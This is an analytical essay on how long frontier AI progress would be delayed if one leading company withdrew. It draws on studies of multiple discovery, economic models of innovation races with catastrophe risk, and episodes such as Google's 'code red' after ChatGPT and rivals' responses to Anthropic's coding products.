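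Even if the 86% were right, it could not be used to estimate the length of the delay, because the period could be a year or a century. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post on why mathematicians often prove a theorem twice, treats proofs as arrivals that can happen any time after the conjecture is first stated. If finders arrive at a constant rate of two per period, the average wait for the next one is half a period, which is six months if the period is a year and five years if it is a decade. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* notes that most of Ogburn and Thomas's multiples fell within the same decade, which is much too coarse for estimating a delay in months.

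### What the lists leave out

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that had only one finder. Lemley's evidence from the courts has a similar weakness. He cites research showing that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. But a patent holder can sue only if somebody else has made something similar, so inventions that nobody else came up with rarely get to court.

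The lists also depend on what counts as the same discovery. Ione's encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery* (1999) requires only that the finders express a *similar* theory, model or invention. Lemley, for example, describes Thomas Edison's light bulb as an existing bulb, developed by two other inventors, with a better filament made of bamboo. Removing Edison might not have delayed electric light much, but it could have delayed a bulb that people wanted to buy.

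John Howells and Ron Katznelson wrote in IPWatchdog (2011) that Lemley had neglected to mention critical facts about the inventions he described. In his reply, *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley wrote of "multiple inventors both building on and racing against each other". That account is believable, but inventors who build on each other's work are not independent, so the others might have been slower if one of them had never started.

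The gaps between independent discoveries of the same thing vary enormously. Eight inventors have some claim to the steamboat, but Robert Fulton patented his version decades after some of the others. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* describes Bernoulli numbers, which appeared in print in Japan in 1712 and in Switzerland in 1713. Both publications were posthumous, so the one-year gap between them doesn't show how far apart the discoveries were. The same paper mentions a theorem about volumes that Pappus found around the year 300 and Paul Guldin found again in the early seventeenth century.

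### Studies with a denominator

A few researchers have looked at all the work in a field and asked how much of it was also done independently by someone else. The economist Matt Clancy compares their results in *How common is independent discovery?*

| What the researchers counted | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 scientists surveyed in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | 2.9% |
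| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | At most 5.6% |
| US patents, from disputes decided between 1998 and 2014 | 0.02% |

The protein figure is probably the most reliable. Structural biologists submit finished structures to a shared database, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on closely related proteins without knowing about each other's results. The 1966 figure relies on scientists' own reports and on Clancy's assumption that they were halfway through their projects. The patent figure is almost certainly too low, since it counts only cases where the patent office held a formal contest over who had invented something first.

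Michaël Bikard found 10,927 pairs of twins another way, by searching the medical literature for papers that later authors kept citing together in the same brackets. They were often published close together, sometimes back to back in the same journal issue. Bikard warns in INSEAD Knowledge that some of these twins are more alike than others. His method also misses papers with few citations, so Clancy doesn't think it can give a reliable rate.

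If somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance each year of publishing an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67%, so rediscovery is far from inevitable. But Clancy suspects that more people find important ideas, and the evidence supports him. The protein group that attracted the most work had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If the annual chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12%, but the average wait would still be about ten years.

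All these rates probably understate how many people could have made a discovery, because most stop trying once they hear that someone else has made it. Wars and closed borders provide a partial test, since they keep the news from spreading. When the First World War cut Allied scientists off from those in the Central Powers, the two groups' papers became less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely explored. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. In both cases, the separated groups made some different discoveries, though they may have had more of the important ones in common.

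### Twins in AI research

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, for pairs from the same year that had different authors and led to similar later work. Only 162 candidate pairs passed the filters, and four of those were on the same topic. Measured duplication is therefore much rarer than *Position* (2024), a paper in favour of publishing negative results, suggests. It asserts that machine learning has become so crowded that researchers are bound to duplicate each other's work.

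Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics. He bases the comparison on Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), who developed the method in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* and applied it to more than 55 million scientific papers and a separate collection of physics papers. They examined the ten landmark papers on which their measure disagreed most with an older one. All ten were part of a simultaneous breakthrough, but that category includes single discoveries that their authors split between two papers, so not every pair was discovered independently.

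Huang's count is probably too low. AI researchers post papers online as soon as they finish them, so a group that comes second by a few weeks may cite the first paper and revise its own. Huang also looked only at links between ICLR papers, which leaves out any twin that appeared at another conference. For example, two groups independently described the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate new data, within four weeks of each other in December 2013 and January 2014, then presented it at different conferences.

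A test of machine-generated ideas gives a much higher rate. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a program that produced 103 research hypotheses, 40 of which matched other people's papers. The match rate ranged from 17% to 67% across topics. Some of those papers were already public when the program made its predictions, and another AI model judged the matches. Still, the result suggests that many ideas are available to anyone who reads the literature, even if few of them are published by more than one group.

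### The Transformer and GPT

Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017. Its central component, attention, dates from September 2014, when a group in Montreal added it to a translation model. That model still processed a sentence one word at a time. The Google team removed the word-by-word processing so that chips could work on the whole sentence at once during training.

Those three years could be evidence that the Transformer was not inevitable, since anyone could have tried the same thing. But five weeks before Google's paper, Facebook researchers published a translation model that also processed whole sentences at once, using a different technique called convolution. Two groups therefore published fast-training translation models within five weeks of each other, though there is no well-known independent equivalent of the Transformer itself. The lack of an equivalent matters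 more, because later models depended on how much the Transformer improved with scale.

Large-scale language-model pretraining raises the same difficulty. In November 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google showed that a model learned to classify text better if it first learned to predict it. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to the Transformer in June 2018 and called the result GPT. Training took about a month on eight chips, which many laboratories could have afforded. Neither secrecy nor a lack of money had stopped anyone from pursuing the idea in the two and a half years between.

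Some people argue that Radford was very hard to replace because a few researchers made the main breakthroughs by following directions that were unpopular at the time. They think nobody else would have built GPT a month later if he had retired. Later events give this view some support. OpenAI kept making the model larger, and by May 2020 GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it. Google had more chips but had not done the same. Even with GPT-3 as an example, other companies took about a year to announce models of similar size.

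On the other reading, pretraining would soon have succeeded without GPT. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a way to pretrain a language model and adapt it to other tasks in January 2018, five months before GPT. The Allen Institute for AI published another approach in February. Google's BERT followed in October and soon became more widely used than GPT. BERT's developers built one version to match GPT's size for comparison, so their work was not fully independent, but the two earlier projects did not draw on GPT.

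The second reading seems right about pretraining, which Radford's absence would probably have delayed by a few months at most. The first seems more convincing about very large models that write text, because without GPT, researchers might have concentrated for longer on models like BERT, which fill in missing words. Li and colleagues similarly think science would have advanced even if Rosalind Franklin's account of DNA's structure had prevailed over Watson and Crick's, but that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

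Radford's later work shows that how hard someone is to replace can depend on the project. In January 2021, Radford and colleagues released CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Five weeks later, Google published ALIGN, a very similar system trained on more than a billion captioned images. Given the size of that dataset, Google had almost certainly started work on ALIGN before it heard about CLIP.

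### From ideas to companies

The historical base rate describes what happens when one scientist drops out of a field of hundreds or thousands, whereas in frontier AI one of three leading companies would drop out. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, qualified his own argument by warning that if too few people work on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". Merton also thought that a scientific genius did the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. A company with thousands of staff and a third of the frontier's chips is at least as hard to replace as such a genius.

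If three equal companies together average two independent findings of an idea per period, removing one company lowers the average to 1.33. By the Poisson calculation, the chance that at least one company finds the idea in that period then falls from 86% to 74%. The companies also keep many of their methods secret. Lemley notes that simultaneous invention becomes rarer when people guard their knowledge closely, because fewer people are in a position to invent.

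A company may still be easier to replace than its ideas. Rivals can reach the same capability without the departed leader's next idea, by using a different method or more chips. The most valuable steps are also often obvious in advance. Clancy thinks an idea has many potential finders if people can see beforehand that it will be important, and few if they can't. Every leading developer already knows that larger training runs, better reinforcement learning and automated research are worth pursuing. The greater risk of delay comes from ideas that look unpromising until one company makes them work, as OpenAI did with very large language models and later with o1.

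The working formula shows roughly how much the base rate matters. The earlier example supposed that 15% of OpenAI's pace came from things that Anthropic had made work first, with OpenAI two months behind and the target 24 months away. If the remaining companies would have found 74% of those things just as soon, Anthropic's exit would cause a delay of 3.1 months. If they would have found only 3%, roughly the rate for protein structures, the delay would be 6.4 months. If they would have found all of them, the delay would still be two months.

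The base rate therefore supports the claim that somebody would eventually make most of a departed company's advances, especially those that people already expect. It is almost no help in estimating whether that would take weeks or years. For the next model or two, the measured two-month gap between the leading companies is much better evidence. History is more useful for distant targets, which may depend on ideas that nobody has yet thought worth trying. For those targets, it gives a reason to expect a delay longer than two months.

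## What economic models of innovation races predict

When one company leaves a race to innovate, the others may do more research or less. In the working formula, this response is part of s, the fall in the remaining developers' pace. Economists disagree about whether losing a rival slows the others down or speeds them up, but their models show what the answer depends on.

### A race without memory

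Suppose three firms are trying to make the same invention. Each would need 12 months on average if it worked alone, and its small chance of success on any given day stays the same however long it has been trying. Each firm's success rate is then 1/12 a month. Three firms have a combined rate of 3/12, so the first success takes 4 months on average. Two firms have a combined rate of 2/12 and need 6 months, so losing one firm delays the invention by two months on average.

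Economists call this race *memoryless* because a firm's past work does not improve its chances of success. No firm is ever ahead, so it makes no difference which one leaves, or when. A withdrawal causes delay only because the time each firm needs depends on luck. If every firm needed exactly 12 months, losing one would cause no delay.

The delay can also recur with each invention. If the losers copy each invention immediately and all firms start even on the next, six inventions take 36 months with two firms, compared with 24 months with three. Progress in frontier AI probably depends much less on luck than in this model, since the frontier's ECI score has risen quite steadily.

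### Whether fewer rivals means more effort

These figures assume that the two remaining firms work as hard as before. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm chooses how much to spend on research and pays it all at the start, and spending more gives it a higher success rate. With fewer rivals, each firm has a better chance of winning the prize, so it spends more. The increase doesn't fully make up for the missing firm, so the invention still arrives later.

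Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and found the opposite response. Their firms pay for research month by month and stop when one of them wins. A firm with many rivals expects the race to end soon, so a high monthly budget won't cost it much in total. With fewer rivals, it expects to pay for longer and is less likely to lose the prize by going slowly, so it spends less. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms change their spending during the race and found the same response when the winner gets a perfect patent.

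To see how much this matters, suppose that doubling a firm's success rate costs four times as much, and ignore interest. With n firms, each firm's success rate is proportional to √(n − 1)/n in Loury's model and to (n − 1)/(2n − 1) in the other two. The figures below are for a fall from three firms to two, starting from the same 4-month race.

| How the two remaining firms respond | Change in each firm's success rate | Average time to invention | Delay |
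|---|---|---|---|
| No change in effort | None | 6.0 months | 2.0 months |
| Research paid for at the start (Loury) | +6% | 5.7 months | 1.7 months |
| Research paid for monthly (Lee and Wilde, Reinganum) | −17% | 7.2 months | 3.2 months |

Reinganum thinks monthly payment is more realistic, because a real firm would stop its research if a rival won the patent. AI developers are harder to classify. They sign contracts for chips years ahead but can end some with 90 days' notice. They also don't stop when a rival reaches a capability first, because a company that reaches it a few months later can still sell its model.

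Rewards for coming second can reverse the result again. In one of Reinganum's examples, the losers copy the invention immediately and at no cost, and all the firms then share the market. Each firm earns a quarter of what a monopolist would if there are three firms, and 44% if there are two. Reinganum's formula implies that when one of three firms leaves, each remaining firm does 67 to 78% more research, depending on how much time is left in the race. Together the two do more research than the three did, so the invention arrives sooner.

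This example exaggerates, because copying in AI takes time and money, and being first earns something. But it shows how an exit could speed up the other developers even if they took over none of the leader's chips or staff, because they would expect to keep more of the market. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, describes conditions under which the number of firms has no effect on total research.

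### When a follower gives up

No firm can fall behind in a memoryless race, which is an obvious weakness for a study of AI developers. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can take one step, take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, or do nothing. Each firm knows how far its rival had got by the end of the previous period, but not what the rival is doing now.

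If the firms are level and close enough to the end, both take two steps per period. If one is two or more steps behind, it drops out because it can't expect to become the favourite. The leader then has no rival and slows to one step per period. So if one of two level firms withdraws, the other halves its speed, and a target 12 steps away takes 12 periods instead of six.

A follower keeps competing if it has a realistic chance of overtaking the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this can happen: a lucky breakthrough at an early stage, or progress that the leader doesn't notice in time. Both exist in AI, where first place on the ECI has often moved from one company to another and companies keep their best models to themselves for months. The three leading companies are therefore unlikely to give up when they fall slightly behind, though a company a year behind might.

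Other models predict a more gradual response. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the same conclusions for a two-stage race. In a laboratory experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), randomly paired participants in a simulated patent race also invested most when tied and least when behind.

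These models have only two firms, but they suggest that the effect of a leader's exit depends on the gap between second and third place. If the leader was well ahead of two evenly matched rivals, its exit would leave them in a close race for first place, and both might speed up. If the leader was level with one rival and well ahead of the next, the closer rival would be left with a comfortable lead and could slow down. Frontier AI was nearer to the second case in mid-October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were level and Google was about three ECI points behind. Three points is less than three months of progress, though, so the remaining leader's advantage would be small.

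Another plausible prediction is that followers work harder than leaders. In Doraszelski (2003), *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a firm's chance of success depends on both its current research and the knowledge it has built up. A firm with a lot of knowledge eases off because it can succeed without much new effort. The follower eventually does more research than the leader. A runner-up that inherited first place might therefore slow down, even with a rival close behind.

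Doraszelski's examples include the Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA. After the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, the project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. If Celera's challenge was the reason, one competitor brought the target forward by up to two years, far more than one would expect from the two-month gap between leading AI companies. But a competitor's departure might not cause an equal delay, because a project that has already expanded may not shrink again.

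### The inverted U, and Intel without AMD

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and co-authors proposed that as competition increases from a low level, innovation first rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph. Tougher competition gives evenly matched firms more reason to innovate to get ahead of each other, but it discourages innovation by firms that are behind because it makes catching up less profitable.

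Aghion and co-authors found this inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation in data on British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents weighted by citations, and competition by low profit margins. The leading AI companies are close together, so the theory suggests that losing a rival would weaken their main reason to innovate. It might encourage companies further back, such as xAI and Meta. But the study compared profit margins across industries and didn't cover the exit of one of three leading companies, so it can't be used to estimate the size of either effect.

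The computer chip industry is a closer comparison. For many years Intel and AMD were the only important makers of processors for personal computers. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimated a model of how the two companies set prices and research budgets, then used it to simulate the industry without AMD. In that simulation, product quality improved 4.2% faster, but Intel's higher prices left consumers worse off by $12 billion a year.

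Processors last for years, so in Goettler and Gordon's model, the chips people already own affect how much they will pay for new ones. A monopolist whose customers all have working chips can't sell many more until it offers something better, so it competes with its own past products. That gives it a reason to innovate even without a rival. It can also charge more for each improvement than it could if it had a rival, so it earns more by innovating.

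Much of this explanation doesn't apply to AI. Customers mostly rent AI models, through subscriptions or by paying for each use, so a company keeps earning money from an old model for as long as people use it. Without rivals, it could collect that money without building anything better. The nearest thing to a durable good is an open-weight model, which users can keep indefinitely. Even a company with no close rival would have to offer something better than the free models, but it could improve its own models more slowly and still stay ahead.

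The effect could also go in a different direction in AI. In Goettler and Gordon's model, competition increases innovation if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or if the market is growing fast. The AI market is growing very fast, and many business customers pay extra for the best model. The estimate of Intel's response to losing AMD is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would speed up. It is also about how the stronger company would respond to losing the weaker one, whereas the question in AI is what happens when a leader leaves.

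### Gan's model of racing AI companies

None of these models includes the fear of catastrophe, which AI companies' leaders often mention as a reason to slow down. Gan adds it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three equal companies race from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A company that devotes a larger share finishes sooner and has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

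A company in the model accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets r at 0.25% and κ at 0.075, so that a head start of a year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize is worth three times as much as each company's other business.

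| Companies | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months |

In Gan's model, each company races harder when there are more of them, and going from three companies to two lengthens the race by almost ten months. Most of that delay comes from the questionable assumption that the industry's total danger stays the same however many companies there are. When one of the three leaves, each of the other two becomes responsible for half the danger instead of a third, and so has more reason to be careful. A company that withdrew would more plausibly take its share of the danger with it.

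Gan also gives a formula for the case where each company poses a fixed danger. Under that formula, the hazard reduction needed falls only from 8.3% to 7.5% when the third company leaves. Interpolating between Gan's results gives an estimate that the two remaining companies would spend about 34% of their computing power on research and finish in about 20 months, a delay of about two months rather than ten.

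Gan calculated what happens when one company slows down on its own and got nearly the same answer. The first row below shows the ordinary race, and the arrival times follow from Gan's formula for how research spending affects speed.

| Research share of the company that slows | Research share of its two rivals | Rivals arrive after | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three slowed equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
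| 50% (no slowing) | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |

The last row is very close to a research stop. The rivals reduce their research share by almost a third but arrive only two months later, because their growing stock of chips partly offsets the cut. Their pace falls by about 10% over the whole race. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of what the same restraint by all three companies would achieve.

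With one company out of contention, the rivals slow down because each has roughly an even chance of winning the prize, so it has less to gain by going faster and more to lose in a catastrophe. Their response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three equal companies slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times each company's other business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan assumes it is worth exactly three times as much, so in this model the others don't respond to a slight slowdown.

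The model also assumes an 18-month race and a 75% chance of catastrophe, both taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, a month's delay in the ordinary race reduces the hazard by only 1.7%, compared with 8.3% in the main case. The model leaves out anything rivals might gain or lose directly from an exit, including chips, researchers, customers and a leader to copy. The 10% therefore illustrates how strongly rivals might react to weaker competition if they believe they are in great danger.

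### When the rival may stop too

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), companies with similar motives respond differently. Two companies each choose a speed between zero and a fixed maximum. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. Both companies always go at full speed if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, they can settle into a pattern where the leader pauses at some distance beyond the safe level while the follower races to catch up.

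In either case, a follower goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader, so the leader's halt doesn't slow it down at first. It then faces the same danger that made the leader pause, and it may pause too. Research costs nothing in this model and the maximum speed is fixed, so the follower can't speed up in response to an exit.

*Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models something closer to a permanent withdrawal, because a company that stops can't start again. The remaining company always goes at least as far as a monopolist would. If the technology is already so dangerous that getting further ahead of a stopped rival isn't worth the risk, the remaining company stops at once. An exit at that point could permanently stop the frontier from advancing, but only if the rival sees the exit and agrees about the danger. If a company exits before that point, its rival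 continues.

Two companies may each be continuing only because the other is. If so, one company's withdrawal could lead the other to stop, which is a strong reason to doubt that stopping alone achieves nothing. But this holds only if both companies judge the risk similarly, and a third, less worried company could keep the frontier moving.

### What the models leave to measurement

Most of the models predict that two companies do less research in total than three, although each may do more than it did before the third left. The exceptions require special conditions, such as very easy copying or customers who already own the product. In most models, the remaining companies' response also depends on how much a company gains by being first. That response is much less certain than the fall in total research, and small differences can change it.

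The table below applies the working formula to the responses the models predict, assuming that the runner-up is two months behind and that the leader would have reached the target in 24 months. It treats a change in a firm's success rate or rate of innovation as an equal change in its pace.

| Model | Change in the remaining developers' pace | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Reinganum, free and immediate copying | +67% to +78% | −8 to −9 |
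| Loury | +6% | 0.5 |
| Goettler and Gordon | +4% | 1.0 |
| Gan, one company almost stops | −10% | 5.0 |
| Lee and Wilde, Reinganum with a perfect patent | −17% | 7.2 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, no rival left | −50% | 28 |

The first and last rows don't describe frontier AI, where being first is worth something and at least two strong companies would remain. The other four rows give delays ranging from half a month to seven months. To narrow that range, economists would need to know how much extra revenue first place brings and how AI developers have changed their research budgets when a rival pulled ahead or fell back. A 5% increase or cut would be hard to detect in those budgets, but the delay would be 0.8 months with the increase and 3.4 months with the cut.

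## The leader's effect on rivals' spending and urgency

A leading developer may speed up its rivals even if they learn none of its methods. Its products show investors what AI can do, which persuades them to fund the whole field, and threaten rivals' existing businesses, which makes those companies hurry. If this *pacesetter hypothesis* is right, the leader's withdrawal would slow the remaining developers, and s in the working formula would be positive.

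At least three times since 2022, one company's product has alarmed another into changing its plans. These episodes support the hypothesis only to the extent that the alarmed company did something it wouldn't have done anyway.

### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". Grant and Metz reported that Google moved teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments onto new AI products until its conference the following May. A New York Times article that Deccan Herald republished in January 2023 said that Google's founders had come back to review the company's AI strategy and that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. The Decoder reported that Google also intended, within months, to put generative AI into every major service with more than a billion users. Later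 in 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

Some of this work had started earlier. Google already let a small number of people use LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google executives met to review plans for products due in May, and the company had almost certainly begun work on some of them before ChatGPT's release.

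Pichai has since said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Google opened the chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Taken literally, his remark means that OpenAI barely changed the date. But Pichai has an obvious reason to play down how far behind Google was. In the longer version quoted by NDTV, he added that releasing the chatbot at that point would have carried a lot of risk, so Google might well have waited longer. Microsoft added to the pressure in February 2023 by launching a search engine built on ChatGPT's technology (Fortune, 2023).

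ChatGPT may have changed Google's release dates quickly, but it took much longer to affect the frontier. Google's first Gemini model matched ChatGPT on several benchmarks in December 2023, but Google didn't take first place on the ECI until spring 2025, more than two years after the code red.

The large cloud companies' capital spending also rose later than the alarm would suggest. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the companies' accounts.

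| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Microsoft (years ending in June) | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 |

Together the four companies spent about 6% less in 2023 than in 2022, then 55% more in 2024. Amazon's total includes warehouses, which it was building more slowly after the pandemic, so the fall in 2023 doesn't show that AI spending fell. Meta's figures are more informative. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, it planned to spend $34 to $39 billion in 2023 and attributed almost all of the increase to AI capacity, but it ended up spending less than $34 billion.

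Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly $10 billion, may not have been a direct response to ChatGPT, because the two companies were already discussing new funding in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

Companies need a year or more to order chips and build data centres, so the jump in 2024 could be a delayed reaction to ChatGPT. It could equally be a reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, or to the revenue AI products had begun to earn by then.

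### Karnofsky and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, suggested in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) that a successful and careful AI company could make the world safer. When he debated this with readers in June 2023, one objected that such a company would make the race worse by pressuring whoever was in front. The reader guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor.

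Karnofsky accepted that the effect existed but thought it was small, because any one company is only part of the pressure on the others. The reader replied that OpenAI had hardly any competitors besides Anthropic. Google had not been a serious one for months, the reader argued, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed after ChatGPT and again after GPT-4.

They also disagreed about whether releasing a product early speeds up AI progress. The reader argued that releasing a product months early brings advanced AI forward by at least as many months, because money and talent arrive sooner and their effects compound. Karnofsky called this a big leap. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and the companies already in the field had enough money to go at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would still have been as impressive, with the same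 revenue potential.

Karnofsky described two possible models of investment. In the first, ChatGPT caused as much excitement as the field could use, and after that only time limited how fast money and people could arrive, so an earlier ChatGPT would have meant an earlier boom. In the second, investment depends on the capabilities people can see, so ChatGPT's release date matters little as long as GPT-4 comes out when it did. He thought the truth was somewhere in between, with revenue playing a large part. He added that a later ChatGPT would also have delayed policymakers' attention, which might have helped slow AI down.

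GPT-4 came out 3.4 months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same investment boom, ChatGPT brought the extra investment forward by 3.4 months at most. If that investment made progress 10% faster, the frontier gained roughly ten days at most (3.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 months).

In a separate argument about ChatGPT, one AI researcher estimated that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while a critic put the delay closer to 8 to 16 weeks. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors when it came out about 15 weeks later, the lower estimate implies that the boom sped up progress by 7 to 27% during those weeks. The higher estimate implies a speedup of 54 to 108%, which is hard to believe because the boom hadn't yet raised the cloud companies' total spending. This calculation leaves out a small chance, which the critic also counted, that ChatGPT had made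 a huge difference to the race between Google and Microsoft.

Karnofsky's argument about ChatGPT seems stronger, because GPT-4 followed so soon. But a leader's withdrawal could have a larger effect if no rival showed a comparable advance for a year, because investors wouldn't see one until then. Karnofsky worried more about acceleration in mid-2022 than after ChatGPT, when he thought one more company would add much less to a race already under way. By the same reasoning, one company's withdrawal today would probably do little to reduce its rivals' urgency.

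### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's alarm

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and on December 1 Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that the code red was to last eight weeks and mentioned earlier alarms over DeepSeek and Claude.

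OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later and said it beat all existing models by a wide margin across many tasks. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that outside testers had been using the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had finished it before the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped with the release but hadn't determined its date. However, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* (Warren) described the release as coming sooner than expected. The code red may have brought the release forward by days or weeks, but it can't have contributed much to the model's capabilities.

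OpenAI also made its largest spending plans before Gemini 3 came out. On November 6, Altman put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Under the code red, OpenAI moved people and chips between projects for two months, but there is no sign that it raised the total. The code red may have slowed some work that mattered for the frontier, since agents were among the delayed projects. Altman soon said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

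OpenAI has raised similar alarms over at least three competitors, so it would still have rivals to worry about if any one of them withdrew.

### Anthropic's coding products

Anthropic's success with programmers had a larger effect on its rivals' plans. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, after its coding tool, Claude Code, went viral.

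In March 2026, OpenAI's leaders called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call", according to Quartz, and Simo told staff they could not afford to be distracted by "side quests". Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI then shut down its video app, Sora, dropped plans for video in ChatGPT and scaled back its shopping features to concentrate on coding and other productive uses. *No More Side Quests* (Jordamøn, 2026) recounts that OpenAI also planned to merge ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its web browser into a single desktop app. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Codex quickly closed much of the gap with Claude Code.

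Google reacted too. That month, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described Google as anxious about falling behind and trying to unite its scattered coding projects. Google DeepMind set up a special team to improve its coding models, with Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu directly involved, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. But within months Google was reorganising the team because it was still struggling to catch up with Anthropic, according to Woo's *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team*.

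Even without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have worked on coding. In December 2025, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2's coding skills, and its chief operating officer said he thought about business customers every day. Sora used a lot of computing power and made no profit, so OpenAI had reason to close it before selling shares to the public, whatever Anthropic did. Still, OpenAI stopped several products soon after its leaders cited Anthropic's rise, so Anthropic probably brought at least some of these decisions forward.

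This is the best of the three cases for the pacesetter hypothesis, because coding tools also speed up AI research. Google's team particularly emphasized models that could write code for Google itself. If Anthropic's success persuaded rivals to build such tools even a few months early, their later models may also have arrived sooner. But most of that effect has already happened. OpenAI and Google now know how valuable coding is, so Anthropic's withdrawal would remove only the pressure on them to look for whatever it might have found next.

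### What rivals would inherit

A leader's exit also helps its rivals, because they can gain its customers, revenue and investors. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky predicted that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. He worked at Anthropic by then, so he had an interest in the argument, but the financial figures support it.

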